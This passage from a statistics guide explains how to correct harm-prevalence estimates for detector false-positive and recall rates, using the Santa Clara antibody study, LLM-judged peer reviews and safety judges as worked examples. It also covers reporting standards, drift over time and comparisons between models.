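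A Bayesian analysis can also account for the uncertainty in f when estimating prevalence, but it needs prior assumptions about each rate. *When Bayes goes bad* describes a survey in Melbourne, Australia, in which 77 of 4,799 blood donors tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The same test had wrongly flagged 3 of 800 known negatives. As the analysts added variables such as postcode and age, the estimated prevalence kept falling toward zero. According to the paper, weak priors on the added variables lowered the estimated specificity, so the model attributed more of the positive tests to error. Reporting the estimate under several priors, and with and without the extra variables, would reveal such a problem.

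A reasonable rule is to use the delta method when the validation set contains at least a few dozen false positives, and melding or test inversion when it contains fewer. These intervals account only for chance error.

### The Santa Clara antibody study

In April 2020, Eran Bendavid, John Ioannidis and colleagues used Facebook to recruit 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and tested them for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. The result mattered because many unrecorded infections would mean that the virus killed a much smaller share of infected people than case counts suggested.

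The team weighted the participants to match the county's population, which nearly doubled the positive rate. They then corrected that rate for test errors and used the delta method to compute the interval. One of their three calculations gave a prevalence of 2.75%, with an interval from 2.01% to 3.49%. Critics replied that all 50 positives could have been false positives.

Toulis (2020) made this objection in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, using the test's validation data, which had 2 false positives among 401 known negatives. That gives an f of 0.5%, but the exact interval runs from 0.06% to 1.79%. An f of 1.5% lies inside that interval and would produce about 50 false positives among 3,330 people without antibodies. A test with that f would make two or fewer mistakes on 401 negatives about 6% of the time, so the data don't rule it out at the 5% level.

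Toulis's method considers every combination of f, r and prevalence, and rejects those under which the observed counts would be among the least likely results. The combinations it kept had prevalences from 0% to 2% among the participants. This range is cautious, because the method can keep a combination that fits the data far worse than another. For example, it kept one with zero prevalence, which made the observed counts about 23,000 times less likely than one with 1.2% prevalence did. Toulis favored a range of 0.7% to 1.5%, partly because a prevalence of zero was implausible in a county of two million people.

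Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, used the same 401 negatives and found that the probability distribution for the prevalence had two peaks, one at zero. The delta method describes only the area around one peak, so it missed the other. Baxter's interval for the county was 0.09% to 3.51% with a prior that gave every value of f equal weight, and 0.27% to 3.63% with a prior that favored values near 1%.

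Part of the difference arises because Baxter corrected the raw counts before scaling them up to the county, which also scaled up the false positives that the correction subtracts. If f is the same for everyone, the correction should come after the weighting, as in the original study, so Baxter's estimates are probably too low. However, when he applied the delta method in that same order, the lower end of the interval was still 1.74%, so most of the drop toward zero came from the uncertainty in f.

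The validation counts differ between the reanalyses. Cai and colleagues, who include Bendavid and Ioannidis, give the first version's counts as 3 false positives among 371 negatives. If f were 1.5%, 3 or fewer false positives would occur about 19% of the time instead of 6%, so these counts are weaker evidence against the critics' explanation. The counts for known positives also differ. The test caught 178 of 197 in Toulis's data, 103 of 122 in Baxter's and 130 of 157 in Cai's. The differences in recall change the estimate by at most about a tenth and have almost no effect on whether the interval reaches zero.

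The main results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Analysis | False positives / known negatives | Prevalence among participants | Prevalence weighted to the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, delta method | 2 / 401 | – | 2.01% to 3.49% |
| Toulis | 2 / 401 | 0% to 2% | – |
| Baxter, prior favoring an f near 1% | 2 / 401 | – | 0.27% to 3.63% |
| Cai and colleagues, first data | 3 / 371 | 0% to 2.06% | 0.29% to 5.17% |
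| Cai and colleagues, more negatives | 16 / 3,324 | 0.68% to 1.87% | 1.39% to 5.28% |

With the first data, all of Cai and colleagues' unweighted intervals included zero except the delta-method interval, which ran from 0.20% to 3.50%. That interval can never include zero because it uses a logit transformation, so a lower end above zero was not evidence that anyone had antibodies.

The larger set of negatives answers the critics' main objection. The test was right on 3,308 of 3,324 negatives, which gives an exact interval for f of about 0.28% to 0.78%. If f were 1.5%, the test would have produced about 50 false positives instead of 16, and the chance of 16 or fewer would be below one in a million. Toulis notes that the study team also revised its analysis using a bootstrap and reported an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%.

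Cai and colleagues also say that most of the apparent false positives were probably real infections, because some of the control samples dated from the pandemic and a negative swab test cannot rule out past infection. They add that most of the remaining false positives came from unusual patients, such as people with extremely high levels of rheumatoid factor, an antibody common in some autoimmune diseases. If both points are right, f was even lower than 0.48%. But that conclusion relies on judgments about individual samples, and the study did not measure how common such patients were among its participants.

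The critics were right that the original interval was too narrow. The weighted interval that Cai and colleagues calculated is 2.6 times as wide as the one first published, even though it uses nearly nine times as many negatives. They pooled negatives from different studies. They say that methods allowing for differences between those studies gave reasonably similar results, but they do not show those results. Gelman and Carpenter's model, which also allows for such differences, gave a wider interval for the participants. The data support the claim that some participants had antibodies, but not a county estimate as precise as 2.01% to 3.49%.

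Weighting caused much of the problem. Half the participants had a weight below 0.48, while a few each counted as many people. When Cai and colleagues simulated surveys with these weights and a specificity of 99.6%, the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true value only 70% of the time. Harm metrics that weight items by views or by sampling probability can have the same problem.

### A corrected rate for AI reviewers

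*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written peer reviews, applied the same correction with even fewer known negatives. It estimated how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs with human labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its estimated f was 3/94, or 3.2%.

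The exact 95% interval for f runs from 0.7% to 9.0%. Holding recall at the measured 87.1% and putting each end into the correction gives these rates of similar pairs:

| Pair of reviewers | Pairs judged | Raw rate | Published corrected rate | Corrected rate if f is 0.7% | Corrected rate if f is 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 0% |
| A human and an AI | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 0% |
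| Two different AIs | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.2% | 14.9% |

If f were 6.0%, the judge's false positives would account for every apparent match between two human reviewers. The judge would then make three or fewer mistakes on 94 negatives about 18% of the time, so an f of 6.0% is consistent with the labels. To account for every match between different AI reviewers, f would have to be 20.7%, which is far outside the interval, so the finding that AI reviewers repeat one another holds.

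The size of the contrast is much less certain. The paper reports that AI reviewers overlap roughly six times as much as humans do. If f is 0.7%, the ratio is less than four, and as f approaches 6.0%, it grows without limit. Differences between groups are more stable than ratios because the same f is subtracted from both rates. The gap between human–AI pairs and human–human pairs is 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points throughout the interval for f, if negative estimates are kept. The paper notes that these two groups' intervals overlap, but most of that overlap comes from the error in f that they share.

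The study published intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related, and redrew f and r each time. Its interval for two human reviewers is 0.0% to 7.7%, which correctly includes zero, but the abstract gives only 3%. The bootstrap range for f was also slightly optimistic. With three false positives in 94, the draws range from about 0% to 7.4%, while the exact interval is 0.7% to 9.0%.

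The choice of negatives adds further uncertainty. The labeled set contained no pairs of human criticisms, and the paper calls it "plausible but untested" that the judge's error rates apply to them. The set also had a larger share of difficult negatives, in which the two criticisms were about the same part of the reviewed paper but made different points. These made up 27 of the 94 negatives (29%), compared with only about 9% of the dissimilar human–human pairs, by the judge's own labels.

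If all three false positives were among those 27, f for human–human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected rate would be about 5.9% instead of 3.4%. Labeling a random sample of human–human pairs would remove this doubt. Measuring a rate of 3.4% to within half its value would take about 580 dissimilar pairs.

### What to report

Readers of the Santa Clara and AI-reviewer papers could redo the calculations because the counts were available. A published harm rate should give the same information:

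- **The flagged rate**, as a number of flagged items out of the number scored, with the period and the unit (messages, conversations, users or views).
- **The counts behind f and r.** "Specificity 99%" could mean 99 correct out of 100 or 99,000 out of 100,000.
- **How the negatives were drawn**: from which traffic, with what weights, who labeled them, and whether the reviewers could see the detector's output.
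- **The interval and the method used to calculate it**, including whether it allows for error in f and r and whether negative estimates were cut off at zero.
- **The value of f that would bring the estimate to zero**, next to the interval for f.

The corrected estimate is zero when the false-positive rate f equals the flagged rate p, because false positives would then account for all the flags. Since p is already known, finding this value takes no extra calculation. If p lies inside the interval for f, the data do not show that there is any harm.

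In the running example, 20 false positives among 2,000 negatives give an exact interval for f of 0.61% to 1.54%. The flagged rate is 1.089%, so false positives could account for every flag. With 1,920 false positives among 192,000 negatives, the interval is 0.96% to 1.04%, and they could not. A report of the larger study might read:

> The detector flagged 108,900 of 10,000,000 conversations (1.089%). Reviewers who could not see its output labeled other conversations as harmless or harmful. The detector flagged 1,920 of the 192,000 they judged harmless (1.00%, interval 0.96% to 1.04%) and 180 of the 200 they judged harmful. The harmless conversations were a random sample of the same month's traffic. The corrected prevalence is 0.10% (delta method, interval 0.05% to 0.15%). If the false-positive rate were 1.089%, the corrected prevalence would be zero.

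Some designs, such as having reviewers label a sample of flagged items, do not use f. The equivalent figure there is the reviewers' own false-positive rate. In the running example, reviewers would label about 8.3% of flagged items as harmful. They would get the same result if every flagged item were harmless and they mislabeled 8.3% of them. The report should give that percentage and any evidence of how often reviewers make this mistake.

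A percentage published without validation counts can't be checked this way. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. From that figure alone, readers can't tell how many flags were false or how many labeled negatives support it. If it were the uncorrected share of users flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.07% per user would account for all of it. Ruling that out would require testing the detector on about 4,300 harmless users and finding no false positives.

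It also matters whether the rate counts users or conversations. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, someone with ten conversations a week gives the detector ten chances to make a mistake. A false-positive rate of 0.007% per conversation could then produce the whole 0.07%, and ruling that out would take about 43,000 harmless conversations with no false positives.

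## Reusing one estimate over time and across models

Labeling 192,000 negatives is hard to justify for a single measurement, since labeling 15,400 random items and counting the harms directly gives the same tolerance. It is easier to justify if the team can estimate f once and reuse it for every later period or every new model it releases. Reuse works very well for measuring changes in prevalence, as long as f stays constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

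### Changes take fewer labels than levels

Suppose a team corrects the flagged rates of two periods, p₁ and p₂, with the same f and r. The difference between the two corrected estimates is

(p₁ − f)/(r − f) − (p₂ − f)/(r − f) = (p₁ − p₂)/(r − f)

In the estimated difference, the false-positive rate f cancels from the numerator and remains only in the divisor, where it has little effect. In the running example, overstating f by 0.1 percentage points lowers the estimated prevalence by 0.112 points, which is more than the prevalence itself. The same error changes the estimated difference by only about 0.1% of its size.

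Fiedler derives the variance of such a comparison for LLM judges. For two separate samples of traffic, with N₁ and N₂ scored items, it becomes

Var ≈ [p₁(1 − p₁)/N₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/N₂ + (θ₁ − θ₂)² · (f(1 − f)/n₀ + r(1 − r)/n₁)] / (r − f)²

The variance from the labels is now multiplied by the squared change in prevalence, which is tiny for a rare harm. Suppose prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, which raises the flagged rate from 1.089% to 1.178%. With 10 million scored items in each period, 2,000 labeled negatives and 200 labeled positives, the estimated change in prevalence is 0.1 percentage points, plus or minus 0.011. With the same labels, prevalence in either period can be estimated only to within 0.49 percentage points.

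Even 100 labeled negatives would be enough. If the detector flagged one of them, the false-positive rate f could be from 0.03% to 5.4%, but the estimated change would only range from 0.099 to 0.105 points. The amount of scored traffic now limits precision. Measuring a change to within 0.05 points requires about 420,000 scored items per period, and scoring them takes only computing time.

As with the AI reviewers, the ratio between two prevalence estimates still depends on the estimate of f. If the team had estimated f at 0.9% from the 2,000 negatives, it would report that prevalence rose by about half, from 0.21% to 0.31%. If it had estimated f at 1.05%, it would report that prevalence more than tripled, from 0.04% to 0.14%.

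An error in f shifts every month's estimate by about the same amount, so it cancels in the difference between two months but remains in an average over many months. Suppose a team has 192,000 negatives and scores a million items a month. The margin is 0.055 points for one month's estimate and 0.051 points for the average of twelve.

The team could instead label 16,000 new negatives each month and use each month's own f. For the same total number of labels, the yearly average would be about as precise as before and would reflect any changes in f. But the errors in the estimates of f would no longer cancel when comparing two months, so the margin on a monthly change would be about 0.25 points instead of 0.03.

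### When the false-positive rate drifts

If f changes by Δf while the prevalence stays the same, a team that keeps using the old value will report a change of

(1 − θ)Δf / (r − f)

A rise in f from 1% to 1.05% therefore looks like a rise in prevalence of 0.056 points, more than half the true prevalence, even though harm has not changed. With 10 million scored items per period, this false change is more than ten standard errors from zero, so the usual interval would make it look conclusive. Recall matters less here too, because a fall in r from 90% to 80% would look like a fall in prevalence of only 0.011 points.

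One cause of drift is an update to the detector. Dobi and colleagues note that LLM providers change their models, so Pinterest fixes the version where it can and tests each update against expert labels. The human labels remain useful after an update because, as Fiedler points out, a team can run a new judge on the items it has already labeled. Rescoring 192,000 stored negatives requires no new human review, provided that the team is allowed to keep them and that they still resemble the traffic.

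The mix of users can also change. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations are about violent fiction, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.79% of the rest, so the overall f is 1%. If violent fiction grows to 6.2% of harmless conversations, f rises to 1.05%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group, and combining the results. This handles a change in the mix of groups, but not a change within a group.

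A new AI model may write differently from the one whose outputs the team labeled. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used an LLM to rewrite model responses in other styles and ran several safety judges on the results. A storytelling style had almost no effect on human judgments, but it raised one judge's false-positive rate by 6 percentage points and the miss rates of three others by 12 to 24 points. Rewriting the responses as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. A real change of model may have a smaller effect than these test rewrites, but 6 points is 120 times the drift in the example above.

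A policy change affects f because it changes which items count as harmless. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe, even when instructed to apply a different policy. Suppose a new policy permits half of what the old one prohibited, and the detector keeps flagging it. The flagged rate stays at 1.089%, so the old f and r still give a prevalence of 0.1%, although the true prevalence is now 0.05%. The newly permitted items are now false positives, which raises f to about 1.04%.

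Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labeling decisions and changes in topic move estimates from day to day more than sampling error does.

### Checking for drift with flagged items

Measuring the precision of the flags helps show whether a rise in the flagged rate comes from more harm or more false positives, which the flagged rate alone can't show. If the flagged rate rises from 1.089% to 1.139% because of more harm, precision rises from 8.3% to 12.3%. If the same rise comes from drift in f, precision falls to 7.9%.

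Labeling about 300 randomly chosen flagged items is enough to tell a rise in harm from a drift in f. On average, reviewers would find 37 harmful items if harm had risen and 24 if f had drifted. With a cut-off between 30 and 31, a team would mistake a rise in harm for drift about one time in eight and make the opposite mistake about one time in thirteen. At one item a minute, the labeling takes five hours. The check assumes the earlier precision is well known, which becomes more realistic as labels from past checks accumulate.

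*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) argues generally for this kind of audit, in which a team uses a small labeled sample from the new population to test whether an old calibration still holds. Without that sample, the team has to assume it does. For a rare harm, the audit should concentrate on flagged items, because 300 random items would include only about three flagged ones.

The check also limits which changes a team should believe. With 300 labels, the standard error of the current f is about 0.018 points, so the check can usually detect a drift of 0.05 points but not one of 0.01. Detecting the smaller drift would take about 7,500 labels. Ten million scored items are enough to detect a change of 0.01 points in the corrected estimate, but with only 300 labels the team couldn't tell whether the change came from harm or from false positives.

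As the earlier section on flagged items explained, the same 300 labels also give the current prevalence to within about 0.04 points without using f. The old f is therefore not needed to estimate prevalence in a month with a check, but it remains useful for tracking changes between checks. Neither method can detect a fall in recall, because that would require labels on unflagged items.

### When Pinterest applies the correction

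Pinterest normally publishes its LLM's uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of that rate. This rule limits error in the level of the published rate, but an LLM whose f stays below the threshold can still create a false trend. Dobi and colleagues therefore also apply the correction when the gap between the LLM's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. Pinterest tracks that gap by having people label a random part of the daily sample.

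Suppose the measured rate is 0.1% and f is just under 0.01%. If f rises by half, the measured rate goes up by about 5%, the smallest weekly change that Pinterest's system typically detects. An alert triggered by that increase would be false, even though the measured rate would still be roughly right.

When a rise triggers an alert and experts confirm that the labeler caused it, the team estimates f and r again and applies the correction. It also recalculates the affected days, because correcting only the later days could put an artificial jump in the series.

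### Which estimates survive a change in prevalence

Even if f and r stay the same, some methods fail when a team applies old labels to a period with a different prevalence. Lee and colleagues compare the assumptions behind several of these methods. The table shows what must stay constant for each method to work, and the result it gives in the running example if prevalence has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%. Each method combines labels from the old period with the new period's flagged rate of 1.178%.

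| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate when the truth is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | Prevalence | 0.100% |
| Precision-based estimate | Share of harm among flagged and among unflagged items | 0.107% |
| PPI++ with its best λ, 0.08 | Average human label minus λ times the machine label | 0.107% |
| PPI with λ = 1 | Average human label minus the machine label | 0.189% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | f and r | 0.200% |

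The precision-based estimate multiplies the new flagged rate by the old precision of 8.3% and adds a small allowance for missed harm. It misses most of the increase because precision has risen to 15.3%. PPI++ misses the same amount because its λ reflects the low precision at the old prevalence. PPI with λ = 1 comes closer because its estimate changes by the full change in the flagged rate, but it still misses 11% of the increase and would miss more if recall were lower.

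Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulation. Half the test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the validation set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. The other methods are sound when their labels come from the new population, as they normally do in PPI.

Government statisticians face the same choice when they use a classifier every month, for example to count houses with solar panels in aerial photographs, but can't afford new labels each month. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, prove that the bias of the precision-based estimate is proportional to the change in prevalence and does not shrink as the validation set grows. In the running example, the bias is 93% of the change. They advise against using this estimate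 for time series unless new labels are available in each period.

They also found that for rare classes, small validation sets and weak classifiers, the precision-based estimate had a lower mean squared error than the Rogan–Gladen correction no matter how much the prevalence had changed, because the correction was so noisy. The running example is similar: with fewer than about 15,000 negatives, the correction's standard error is larger than the 0.093 points by which the precision-based estimate misses the new level.

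But the precision-based estimate does this by nearly repeating the old estimate, so it is useless for detecting a change. The difference between two Rogan–Gladen estimates is accurate even with 2,000 negatives, so a team that mainly wants to know whether harm is rising should use that difference and be cautious about the estimated level of harm.

### Comparing models

Using one model's f and r to correct another model's rate is riskier than reusing them over time, because the detector may err differently on the two models' outputs. Fiedler studied this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two LLM judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The benchmark's answer key provided the true accuracy.

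Fiedler used a third of the questions as the validation set. In the shared design, he estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a company might when it has labels for its current model but none for a new one. He proposes first checking r − f for each model and the difference in r − f between the models, where r is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

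In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
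| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw comparison had the wrong sign because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction canceled f and divided the raw difference by Qwen's r − f, which was 0.38. This made Gemma's apparent deficit 2.6 times as large and roughly doubled the distance from the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong result, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the difference. With the other judge, the shared correction also gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign, −21.8 points.

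Fiedler's diagnostics clearly flagged a problem in this case. For Gemma, r − f was only 0.09, and the interval for the difference between the models excluded zero. In mathematics, the diagnostics flagged no problem, but the shared correction still made Gemma look worse by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, when the models were almost equal. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates.

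These accuracies were above 70%, so the results say little about the size of the problem for a rare harm. What carries over is Fiedler's formula for the bias. When a team corrects model A's rate with model B's error rates, the bias is

[θ_A(r_A − r_B) + (1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B)] / (r_B − f_B)

In the biology test, the first term dominated because most answers were correct. For a rare harm, the second term dominates, so Fiedler's second diagnostic is a poor guide. If recall were 10 percentage points lower for model A, r − f would differ by 0.10, which looks alarming, but the prevalence estimate would be off by only 0.011 points. If f were instead 0.1 points higher, r − f would differ by only 0.001, but the estimate would be off by 0.11 points. For rare harms, a team should compare the false-positive rates directly.

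A safety judge's error rate can differ greatly between models, even current ones. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had four models answer medical questions, many of which lacked necessary information. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged whether the answers were unsafely overconfident. The share of answers judged unsafe was 54 percentage points higher with GPT-5.4-nano than with Claude Sonnet 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. Two physicians reviewed a sample of answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe, and agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 that they could assess. GPT-5.4-nano's false-positive rate therefore probably differs widely between models.

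The false-positive rate, f, also seems to have differed between prompts. An instruction to check whether the evidence was sufficient cut the share of answers flagged by the first judge from 49.3% to 24.7%. In a separate sample of 72 answers, physicians' labels put the judge's f at 45% and its recall at 100%, although the recall estimate rests on only six unsafe answers. With those rates, the estimated prevalence would be about 8% before the instruction and −37% after it. Since f can't exceed the flagged rate, it was at most 24.7% with the new prompt. The physicians' sample deliberately included difficult cases and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer, so its f did not apply to the main comparison.

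To compare two models on a rare harm, reviewers can label flagged items from each. Labeling about 580 flags per model gives an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05-point difference in f, if the other rates are close to those in the running example. If the difference is too large to use a single estimate of f in the comparison, the same labels provide a separate estimate for each model.
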